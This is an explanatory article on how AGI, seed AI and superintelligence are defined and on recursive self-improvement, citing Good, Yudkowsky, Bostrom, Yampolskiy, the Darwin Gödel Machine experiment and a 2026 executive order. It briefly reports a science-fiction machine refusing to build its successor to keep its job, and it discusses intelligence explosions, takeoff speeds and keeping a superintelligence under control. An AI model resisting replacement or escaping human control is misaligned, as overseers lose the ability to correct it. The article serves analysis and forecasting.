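# Seed AI, superintelligence and the question of when a general AI system first outperforms humans

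## The question and its basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth of ability of a human being. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, and a seed AI is a system designed to improve itself. All three terms appear in forecasts of when a general AI system will first outperform humans. Forecasters have proposed dates since the 1960s, and those dates lie decades apart. Some of the spread comes from disagreement about how fast the technology moves, and much of it comes from forecasters predicting different events.

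An event needs a definition before it can have a date, and a small change of wording can move the date by decades. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that in surveys of experts, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The two sound like nearly the same event, since machines that do every task better and more cheaply would seem to leave nothing to automate. The 69-year gap shows how much the definition matters, whether or not either date is accurate.

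### One system, two verdicts

Most of the systems now in dispute are language models. A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text, and it can write by doing this repeatedly. Its predictions depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how strongly each part of the program affects the others. Software sets the weights through training. It runs the model on enormous amounts of text, compares each prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers then usually train the model further, for instance on conversations or on problems with checkable answers. Researchers compare the finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them.

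Alan Turing proposed the Turing test as a practical substitute for the question of whether machines can think. In the test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges held five-minute conversations with a human and a machine at the same time, then said which was the human. When GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI released in early 2025, was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. By Turing's criterion, a general AI system has already outperformed humans.

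By another criterion, it had not happened. A team led by Dan Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, scored AI models against a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence. The most capable system they tested was GPT-5, which OpenAI released some months after GPT-4.5. Fortune (2026) gives GPT-5's score as 57%, so the earlier model is very unlikely to have met the standard.

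The Turing test measures skill at impersonation more than range of ability. Judges took GPT-4o, a capable language model that Jones and Bergen included as a baseline, for the human 21% of the time, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that uses scripted replies, 23% of the time. Other ways of defining AGI also give conflicting results. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on psychological testing or the ability to learn new skills. Under definitions based on economic effects, the claim could not be judged without data on how far machines had replaced workers. One person did all the scoring, so the exact pattern deserves some caution. The disagreement has persisted as models have improved.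 In September 2026, Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI had come years earlier by some older definitions, but that by others AI systems lacked essential faculties.

### Four questions in one

The question of when a general AI system first outperforms humans contains at least four others: how broad the system is, how good it is and compared with whom, how independently it works, and whether it improves itself. A forecast that answers only one or two of these does not fully specify the event it predicts. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) is the best-known attempt to separate them. It rates systems separately for performance, generality and autonomy.

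A system can have breadth without a high level of performance, or the reverse. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the first large language models, in Musser's comparison, were general but barely articulate. Breadth is also a matter of degree. The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to Morris and colleagues' division of systems into narrow and general, and would replace it with five degrees based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

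Aguilera Briones lists three things that phrases such as "better than humans" usually leave unsaid: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The choice of humans alone can change a verdict. Morris and colleagues call a system "Competent AGI" when it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise it in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). Three years after Morris and colleagues, a second Google DeepMind group with several of the same members proposed comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). Hardly anyone in a sample of the general public would draft contracts better than the median lawyer does, so a system could easily pass one of these tests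 and fail the other.

Independence has become harder to judge as language models have turned into agents. An agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps. It takes an action, such as running code or opening a web page, observes the result and chooses the next action. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in *AGI*, an overview by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. By this definition, a model that gives excellent answers but needs a person to direct every step does not qualify.

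The harness also makes it unclear what exactly is outperforming humans. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, tools included, because that is what people use and because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They admit that this is oddly like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If the system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of its ability to search. The harness can also have a very large effect on scores. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the same weights, scored 62.7% on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

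People often treat self-improvement as part of AGI without noticing. Burnell and colleagues point out that many current systems learn only during training or from the text they are currently given. Such a system does not carry what it learned on one task over to the next unless its developers or its harness provide a way to do so. Even lasting learning would fall short of the self-improvement that matters to forecasters, in which a system works on its own design. That work may not require full generality. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a series of levels with numerical conditions and places "self-improving AI" two levels below "full AGI". To reach the lower level, a system needs a measurable gain in capability relative to the resources it uses, sustained for a week in a single domain, and must make changes to itself that others can audit.

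### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea that started most of this discussion did not make these distinctions. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, based on talks from 1962 and 1963. Its central argument is only a few lines long and runs as follows.

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
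2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones in their turn. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

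The argument depends largely on the definition. If the first two steps hold, the machine is a better designer than any individual person. The explosion requires two further assumptions. Because teams build computers, the machine would have to out-design the whole team that built it, not just its cleverest member. The gains would also have to hold up from one generation to the next, because improvements that shrink fast enough level off. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he does not argue for either assumption in the passage where he draws that conclusion.

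Good also considered a less serious objection, from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could instead improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment. So the machine he had in mind could get better by building successors or by rebuilding itself, and he saw no great difference between the two.

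Superintelligence and self-improvement thus entered the discussion as a single idea. Good's machine is superintelligent by definition, and this is why it can improve itself. He barely discusses a machine that works on its own design while still much less able than its makers, or one that surpasses everybody and then doesn't improve further. He thought that until the ultraintelligent machine arrived, people and machines working closely together would probably perform the best intellectual feats.

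Good also gave a date. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. His definition is so demanding that nobody has to argue about the result: he was wrong. (His guesses about the design did rather better. He expected a very large artificial neural network, which would learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement and would need great facility with ordinary language. That is a fair rough description of a modern language model.)

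### Where the term AGI came from

The term "ultraintelligent machine" did not catch on. The term that did originated twice, separately, and the people involved in one of those origins have described it several times.

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant systems at least roughly as complex and as fast as the human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where a human mind would otherwise be needed. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people in jobs such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. Burnell and colleagues omit the words "industrial or military" when they quote this definition,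 which makes it sound broader and much less military than it was.

Almost nobody noticed Gubrud's paper. Some years later, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities, provisionally titled "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), Goertzel recalls that he knew this title was too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel gave the same account in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and added that he learned of Gubrud's earlier use only afterwards. Legg went on to co-found DeepMind and co-wrote *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which also credits him with the term and says he coined it without knowing of Gubrud's paper.

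The accounts differ in small ways. Goertzel dates the exchange to "2002 or so", while Legg's paper gives 2001. In a podcast, AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI*, Goertzel was unsure whether Legg or another researcher, Peter Voss, had made the suggestion. Despite these differences, Gubrud used the phrase first, and its current use descends from the book.

Goertzel preferred "artificial general intelligence" to "strong AI", the term that the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using. "Strong AI" implied that systems like the chess computer Deep Blue were weak, which seemed unfair, and philosophers already used the term for a claim about whether machines have minds. He was never fully happy with "general", since no real system will be good at everything. The name still spread, helped by a workshop in 2006 and a yearly conference from 2008. These attracted researchers who, by Goertzel's account,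 had kept quiet about their ambitions to build general AI because they feared for their reputations.

*Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) used the term for systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and "autonomous self-control" that can solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve new ones that they did not know about when they were created. This definition does not compare the systems with humans, so a forecaster could use it to say when AGI arrives, but not when a system first outperforms a person. Gubrud's definition includes that comparison but covers learning in much less detail. The term therefore had two meanings almost from the start, and the companies that later adopted it added more. The table compares the main definitions so far on the four questions.

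| Definition | How broad? | How good, compared with whom? | How independent? | Self-improving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | All intellectual activities | Far above the cleverest person | Left open | Yes, as a consequence |
| Gubrud, 1997 | Nearly all industrial and military operations that need a human mind | Rivals or surpasses the human brain | Can take a person's place | Not required |
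| Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 | A variety of complex problems and contexts | No comparison with humans | Controls itself | Must learn, need not redesign itself |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | Outperforms humans, without saying which | Highly autonomous | Not mentioned |
| "Competent AGI" in Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Most tasks | Median skilled adult | Rated separately | Not required |

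None of the four definitions of AGI makes self-improvement a condition. In Good's definition, self-improvement follows from ability far above the human level, so the definition does not cover a system that starts to improve itself while still well below that level.

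## Seed AI and superintelligence: two different definitions

Good did not address systems that work on their own design while still much less able than their makers. Eliezer Yudkowsky's term "seed AI" covers them. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a chapter written for a book edited by Goertzel and Pennachin, defines a seed AI as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement".

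The definition of seed AI concerns what a system can do to itself and doesn't require any particular level of ability. Superintelligence is defined by level of ability, regardless of how a system reached that level or whether it can change. People often use the two terms as if they meant the same thing, probably because the best-known story about seed AI ends in superintelligence.

### Improver and content base

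Yudkowsky divides self-improvement into an improver and the content base it works on. In the growth of human culture, the improver is the human brain and the content base is everything people know. Knowledge has grown faster and faster because knowing more makes it easier to learn more, but the brain has barely changed since that growth began.

Yudkowsky calls a process like this weakly self-improving, because the content base contributes to its own growth but the improver stays about as intelligent as it was. He puts human evolution in the same class. Early adaptations for intelligence and language opened the way to further ones and increased the selection pressure for them, but natural selection itself did not become more intelligent.

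In a strongly self-improving process, gains in the content base also raise the intelligence of the improver, as if a mathematics textbook made its readers more intelligent as well as teaching them mathematics. Yudkowsky knew of no such process in nature, but he thought a seed AI would be one.

"Weak" and "strong" describe the structure of the process, not how much it achieves. Weak self-improvement took people from stone tools to computers, while a strong process can be slow at first because its improver may start out very unintelligent. Suppose the content base grows at a rate of s × c, where c is its size and s is the improver's skill. (This equation is not Yudkowsky's.) If s is constant, as in a weak process, c grows exponentially. In a strong process, s rises along with c. If s starts close to zero, growth is almost imperceptible for a long time, but if s then keeps rising without limit,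 c eventually grows faster than any exponential curve. For much the same reason, Yudkowsky cautioned that the exponential growth of human culture does not show that a seed AI would improve at least that fast early on, or at most that fast later.

He also described how the feedback begins. When an AI improves one of its own components, it joins its programmers as a cause of that component, which he calls self-encapsulation. Suppose the AI rewrites the routine that searches its memory, and the programmers later upgrade its reasoning. The AI can then use its better reasoning to improve the memory routine again, so the upgrade produces a second gain in a part the programmers did not touch. That gain does not necessarily lead to a third. If the AI has rewritten only a few small components, these further gains stay small compared with the programmers' own improvements.

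The effect also depends on how deep the AI's changes go. In Yudkowsky's scheme, basic computing machinery supports general mental talents, which combine with learned expertise to produce skill in a particular field, such as programming. Any system that learns can use its skill to gain more expertise. A seed AI would also use its programming skill to rewrite its talents and, harder still, the machinery beneath them.

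### Some intelligence has to come first

Yudkowsky warned against reading too much into the word "seed", which suggests something tiny that grows into something vast. He wrote that seed AI is "not a workaround" for the problem of general intelligence and that it brings no benefit until the system already has some intelligence to use. Most of the chapter is about how to build that intelligence.

His reason is that improving a mind is a hard design problem. A less intelligent AI can understand only smaller parts of a complicated system, such as itself. A young seed AI could therefore work only on small components, using clear measures of success that its programmers had supplied. Without significant intelligence it would remain "nothing more than an optimizing compiler", a program that turns source code into machine instructions and rearranges them to run faster.

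Evolution built human minds without any intelligence, which looks like a counterexample. Yudkowsky answers that evolution makes up for this with enormous amounts of time, but still cannot plan several changes that depend on one another. If an eye needed five separate genes, and each occurred independently in a fifth of the population, only one individual in 3,125 would be born with a complete eye, whereas a designer could plan all five changes together. Blind trial and error might still improve an AI, but it would lose most of the speed that made self-improvement interesting.

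A seed AI may need much less than human-level intelligence at the start. Compilers already outperform programmers at routine low-level optimisation because they are fast and unaffected by boredom. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI with a sense for code, comparable to human sight, might program better than people while remaining less intelligent overall. He therefore expected self-improvement to start before the AI matched its programmers in general ability, even if they still did nearly all the useful work at that point.

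### How later writers changed the term

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term more loosely. His short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) describes a seed AI as a "sufficiently advanced and easily modifiable machine intelligence" that uses its intelligence to create a smarter version of itself. This definition replaces self-understanding with ease of modification. The phrase "sufficiently advanced" keeps Yudkowsky's requirement of some starting intelligence without specifying how much.

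Bostrom introduces the term "seed AI" in a scenario where each cycle of improvement is faster than the last and the system reaches "radical superintelligence" within weeks or hours. He presents this as one possibility and allows for a more gradual transition. But a reader who first encounters the term there sees it as the start of an explosion, which Yudkowsky's definition does not guarantee.

In online forums, the term became narrower. It commonly refers there to an artificial general intelligence that starts with minimal intelligence and recursively rewrites its own source code, without human intervention, until it reaches or exceeds the human level. Starting with minimal intelligence is close to what Yudkowsky warned against, and excluding human help leaves out the early period in which he expected programmers to do most of the work. The focus on source code also fits language models poorly,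 because their abilities lie mostly in their weights. Rewriting the program that runs a model might make it faster, but a large gain would more likely come from new training or a better harness.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, distinguishes between self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015).

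Self-modification changes a program's code without improving the program. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite themselves so that security software will not recognise them, but every version does the same thing. Self-improvement makes the program better, usually by tuning it within a fixed method. A genetic algorithm generates many variants of a solution, keeps the ones that score best and varies those again. Such gains tend to shrink once the program has made the easy ones. Recursive self-improvement requires a program to get better at improving itself, with the potential to replace its whole method several times. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example. He also excludes gains that come only from more resources, such as extra memory, which may make a system run better but do not make it better at improving itself.

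Yampolskiy treats "strong self-improvement" as another name for recursive self-improvement, but he sets a higher standard than Yudkowsky, who requires only that improvements feed back into the improver. Yampolskiy also expects that the gains will not diminish and will become more substantial with time. A system might become a slightly better improver with every change, while its gains halve each round because the remaining problems are harder. It would meet Yudkowsky's standard but not Yampolskiy's, and its total gain would never exceed twice the first one. Forecasts of when recursive self-improvement will begin are therefore ambiguous unless forecasters specify which standard they are using.

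The meaning of "seed AI" also shifts in Yampolskiy's paper. He uses it to mean the smallest program that could start recursive self-improvement, and he assumes it would be the most intelligent AGI in the world, since otherwise people could use the more intelligent one as the seed. He guesses that the process needs roughly human intelligence to begin, but he doesn't rule out less.

He even sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. He argues that the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. The proof works only if a system can already do everything it might one day become able to do, and by that standard a newborn baby can already do calculus. Forecasts concern what a system can do at a given time with given resources,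 and the proof does not rule out improvement in that sense.

Yampolskiy's worry about measuring intelligence is harder to dismiss. A change that makes a program better at chess but worse at poker is not obviously an improvement in intelligence, and no one yet knows how to test for intelligence above the tester's own level. Researchers who build self-improving programs usually avoid these problems by choosing a narrow test and letting the program improve its score.

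### Superintelligence as a level

In his 2009 essay, Bostrom reserves "superintelligence" for a general intellect that far surpasses "the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". A system that beat the best people only narrowly, or only in most domains, would not qualify. The definition does not depend on how the system came about. Bostrom describes one route, whole brain emulation, in which researchers scan a brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer. He notes that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. An emulation that ran much faster than the original brain would owe its advantage to hardware and would not have had to rewrite any part of itself.

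Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, one of which is speed superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as a system that matches the abilities of an ordinary human mind but works much faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, although laboratory experiments and conversations with people would take as long as they do now.

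A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, none of which has to be more intelligent than a person. Their combined performance across many very general domains vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A collective superintelligence is especially good at work that can be split into parallel pieces, and it can grow by adding members or organising them better.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and, as *Quality superintelligence* puts it, "qualitatively much more intelligent". It can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. Yudkowsky's chapter distinguishes this from an advantage in numbers by noting that six humans have a moderate advantage over one human, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.

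No single test would detect all three forms. A speed superintelligence might reach only conclusions that a human expert could eventually reach, so a benchmark without a time limit might not detect it. Testing one member of a collective superintelligence would reveal very little about the whole. All three forms could improve by ordinary means, such as faster chips, more copies or a better human-designed successor.

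### The four combinations

A system can be a seed AI, a superintelligence, both or neither, because the first term refers to whether a system improves itself and the second to how capable it is.

| | Below superintelligence | Superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Does not improve itself | A chess engine, or a language model with fixed weights and a fixed harness | A vastly superhuman system that stays as it was built |
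| Improves itself | A coding agent that gradually improves its own harness | The outcome of the intelligence explosion that Good described |

By Bostrom's definition, both systems in the right-hand column are still hypothetical.

A frozen superintelligence, one that does not improve itself, is not a contradictory idea, though such a system may not stay frozen for long. A superintelligence as Bostrom defines it outperforms the best people in every significant domain, including AI research, so it already has the skill that Good's argument requires. But its owners might keep its weights fixed and deny it the computers it would need to train a successor, or the remaining improvements might be too hard even for a superintelligence. Bostrom's definition implies that the system would be better than people at designing a better AI, if a better one is possible and the system gets the chance.

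A self-improving system may never come near superintelligence, because its gains can run out. Yampolskiy reports a mathematical result by Mahoney that seems to make this very likely. If each program in a sequence writes the next, anyone who has the first program can reproduce the nth by running the sequence and counting to n. A full description of the nth program therefore needs only the first program and n. Writing n takes about log₂ n binary digits, or roughly 20 after a million rounds. Because the information in the program grows only logarithmically, Yampolskiy infers that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice.

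The theorem applies only to a program that receives nothing from outside, whereas a real seed AI could read, run experiments and take measurements. Information in this sense also differs from skill. If a program worked out excellent chess strategy from the rules, describing it would take little more than the rules and the method of calculation, yet it would play far better than a program that knew only the rules. Self-improvement may level off, but the theorem does not show that it will.

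Yudkowsky himself kept self-improvement and level apart. He graded AI systems on several scales at once, one of which describes how far self-improvement has become recursive. It has four stages:

1. A fixed set of routines makes whatever improvements it can find and then runs out.
2. The system searches for improvements, but steady gains require exponentially more computing power, and the kinds of improvement it can find are limited.
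3. The system always has many possible improvements in view, but only upgrades by its programmers bring new kinds within reach.
4. The system's own improvements sometimes make it intelligent enough to find new kinds.

A separate scale for overall intelligence runs from simple tools to systems with the same basic character as a human mind but substantially inferior to it. Yudkowsky deliberately ended the scale there, noting that AI researchers were reluctant to discuss human equivalence or anything beyond it after past claims had fallen short. Even his fourth stage of self-improvement does not require the system to match people.

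### A compiler and Eurisko

An optimising compiler normally improves other programs, but it can also take its own source code as input. Yampolskiy gives illustrative figures in which the first pass might make the compiler 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain. A pass can make the compiler faster but does not change its optimisation methods, so the gains stop once it has applied those methods everywhere it can in its own code.

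Yampolskiy counts an optimising compiler as an example of ordinary, non-recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky puts it at his lowest stage and denies that it improves itself, because it adjusts machine instructions but leaves the program's design unchanged. Either way, the compiler is neither a seed AI nor a superintelligence, even though it does its one job better than people can.

Eurisko came closer to improving its own methods. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat built it and published on it in the early 1980s. The program used heuristics, or rules of thumb, and these heuristics were among the things it changed. A rule that modifies other rules is part of the improver, and the rules it modifies may be too. Eurisko therefore had at least some of the structure that Yudkowsky calls strong, though its ability was far below a human's.

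Yudkowsky credited Eurisko and AM, another of Lenat's programs, with significant and unprecedented results, though he allowed that these were controversial and might have been mildly exaggerated. He was surprised that almost nobody reused Eurisko's design, apparently not even Lenat in his later project, Cyc. He guessed that the program was too complicated to copy without its source code, which was not open. Eurisko shows that a program can work on its own rules without having anything like human breadth. Because its results are controversial, it is much weaker evidence about how far such a process can go.

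### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A more recent experiment, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), has much better measurements. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Realistic systems can't produce such proofs. For instance, a tool for running tests might not help a coding agent, even though it seems certain to, because a tool that suits one agent can confuse another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* replaces the proof with a trial, in which the system changes its own code and is then tested on a benchmark to see whether the new version is better.

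The system consisted of a language model and a harness written in Python. The model that made the changes was a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its weights stayed the same throughout. The harness started with only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

1. The software chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score improved an agent's chances and a large number of offspring reduced them, but no agent's chances fell to zero.
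2. The parent examined logs of its own performance on the benchmark and proposed a new feature.
3. The parent wrote that feature into its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. The software tested the new agent on programming tasks. If the agent ran and could still edit code, it went into the archive. If not, the software discarded it.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. In SWE-bench, an agent is given a software project and a description of a problem, and has to change the code to fix it. The researchers used a version of SWE-bench from which people had removed the unsolvable tasks. Polyglot covers several programming languages, and most of its tasks involve writing a solution in a single file. The agents used Claude for SWE-bench and OpenAI's o3-mini for Polyglot. The researchers also tested the best agents with models and benchmarks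 that weren't used in the search.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with the model from the original run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini in place of the original model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, using the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
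| SWE-bench, using the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agents had changed in fairly ordinary ways. They could view part of a file and replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best one. On SWE-bench, the result was about as good as the best human-built open-source agent checked by the benchmark's maintainers, but behind the best closed systems. On Polyglot, it beat Aider, an open-source coding agent whose developer had used that benchmark for over a year.

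Some of the measured gain is probably luck, because choosing the best of many agents on a small set of tasks favours those that happened to do well on that set. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark. The 50.0% on SWE-bench may also be a little high, because it comes from a subset of tasks, some of which had guided the search. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SWE-bench tasks were likely in the models' training data, but this does not easily explain the improvement, because the model was the same before and after. The transfer results also suggest that most of the gain is real, although the agent developed on Polyglot carried over only 4.5 percentage points to SWE-bench.

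Zhang and colleagues tested whether the improvement was recursive by running a version in which the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, made all the changes. That version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. The full system kept improving, as one would expect if the improved agents were also better at improving agents. The archive also mattered. In a version without it, which always built on the latest working agent, one bad change made later progress harder. In the full SWE-bench run, the line of agents that led to the final winner got temporarily worse at rounds 4 and 56 before it overtook all earlier agents.

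In Yudkowsky's terms, the harness was both the content base and part of the improver, so changes to it could affect how later changes were made. The process was strongly self-improving in that one component, but people had fixed the rest. The language model that did the reasoning never changed, and the agents could not alter the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive.

The results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet show how much this fixed part matters. Although the newer model did no better than the old one in the starting harness, it raised the score from 50.0% to 59.5% in the improved harness, without further self-modification. The better model and the better harness each made the other more useful, but the system could produce only the harness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could also rewrite its own training script and update the model.

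The experiment does not meet Yampolskiy's stricter standard. Eighty rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, cannot show that gains keep growing, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would continue to improve. The experiment also relies on their assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is better at modifying itself. This is plausible because modifying the harness is a programming task, but fixing a bug in somebody else's project is somewhat different from finding a better way to organise one's own work.

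Other systems vary some of these choices. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of a whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. This measure is closer to what matters for recursion than a single agent's score. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while it works. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two further systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that also make the modification procedure editable.

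The Darwin Gödel Machine fits Yudkowsky's definition of a seed AI fairly well, because its makers designed it to modify itself repeatedly and it gained a modest kind of self-understanding by examining its own logs. It also bears out his warning, since the process depended on a language model that could already program, and the system had no part in the training that produced that ability. The system is not superintelligent, as it fixed only half of a set of software bugs.

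### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

On 29 September 2026, Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Used this way, the term does not imply any particular level of ability. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the change applies to official correspondence, websites, reports and similar documents. The order does not change existing laws, regulations or contracts.

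The order defines Super Intelligence using US law's existing definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that can, for human-defined objectives, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. A spam filter predicts which messages are junk, so it counts as Super Intelligence, and so does a chess engine. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's explanation that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when the term "artificial intelligence" first came into use. This explanation compares AI with earlier expectations, while Bostrom's definition compares it with the best human minds.

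The official meaning may change again. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Meanwhile, usage has become inconsistent. A State Department page that Giella examined calls an agreement the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times further down. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a member of Congress from California, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier language models at or near the "high bar" of superintelligence.

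The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, renamed its AI policy programme "Super Intelligence Policy" in November 2026. The programme's director, Hammond, uses the term in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts "along multiple dimensions" and may soon surpass people in every cognitive domain. He considers today's frontier models superintelligent "by any commonsense definition" but recommends that the government not use the word for ordinary algorithms.

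Hammond's standard is still well below Bostrom's, since a system can exceed experts in several respects and fall behind them in others. The date of superintelligence depends heavily on which definition is used. Under the executive order's definition, it arrived decades ago with programs such as chess engines. Hammond thinks it is already here in the latest models. By Bostrom's definition it has not yet arrived, which is also implied by Hammond's own prediction that AI "may soon" surpass people in every domain.

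## The point at which AI drives its own improvement

A seed AI can start out doing almost none of the work on itself. Much of the argument about an intelligence explosion concerns a later period, when the AI does more of that work than people do. Yudkowsky gave the balance between an AI and its programmers a scale of its own, with four stages:

1. The AI can make code run faster, as an optimising compiler does, but cannot improve a design. Programmers gain nothing noticeable from it beyond what an ordinary compiler gives them.
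2. The AI understands a few of its own components and improves them. This hardly speeds up the project, though it gives the programmers a way to measure progress.
3. The AI does a significant part of the work, and the system may even depend on it to keep running, but progress comes almost entirely from the programmers' creativity.
4. The AI and the programmers make roughly the same kinds of improvement. The programmers stay ahead because they are better at it or can put more thinking time into it.

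He describes two further stages outside the list. In one, the AI contributes about as much as people do, and in the other it contributes more.

The share of code that an AI writes is poor evidence of how far it drives its own progress, because an AI can do much of the work while people still come up with nearly all the ideas. It might write 90% of a project's code without making the kinds of improvement that the programmers make.

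An AI that does most of the work of improving itself may still be unable to continue alone. Yudkowsky calls self-improvement open-ended if making every improvement an AI can find leaves it intelligent enough to find more. An AI might do 60% of the work on itself and still stall soon after its programmers left, if they had supplied all the ideas that opened up new possibilities. He compares self-improvement to a row of dominoes, whose arrangement determines whether one falls or all of them do. In 2002 he had no idea where the point of open-ended self-improvement lay, or how fast progress would be beyond it.

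### Bostrom's curve

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point after which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from work others do on it. He counts designing a successor as self-improvement, so the idea also covers a model that helps build the next model.

The crossover is one of four marks on a curve that plots the capability of the most advanced AI system against time. The lowest is the human baseline, what a representative adult can do with the information and technology available in developed countries. The civilisation baseline, the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, is much higher, and strong superintelligence is vastly higher still. Bostrom calls the climb from the human baseline to strong superintelligence the takeoff. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years,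 and a slow one decades or centuries.

In *Superintelligence 6*, her notes for an online reading group on the book, the researcher Katja Grace suggests that Bostrom probably meant the shape of the curve as an example, not a prediction. The order of the marks could differ. Bostrom fixes both baselines at their 2014 levels, but the crossover shifts with the amount of work everybody else is doing. If the rest of the world's research grew fast enough, a system could become strongly superintelligent by the 2014 standard without ever doing most of the work on itself. A system that was excellent at AI research and little else might reach the crossover while still below the human baseline in most respects.

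### Effort divided by resistance

Bostrom models the speed of the climb with a simple relation:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ resistance to improvement

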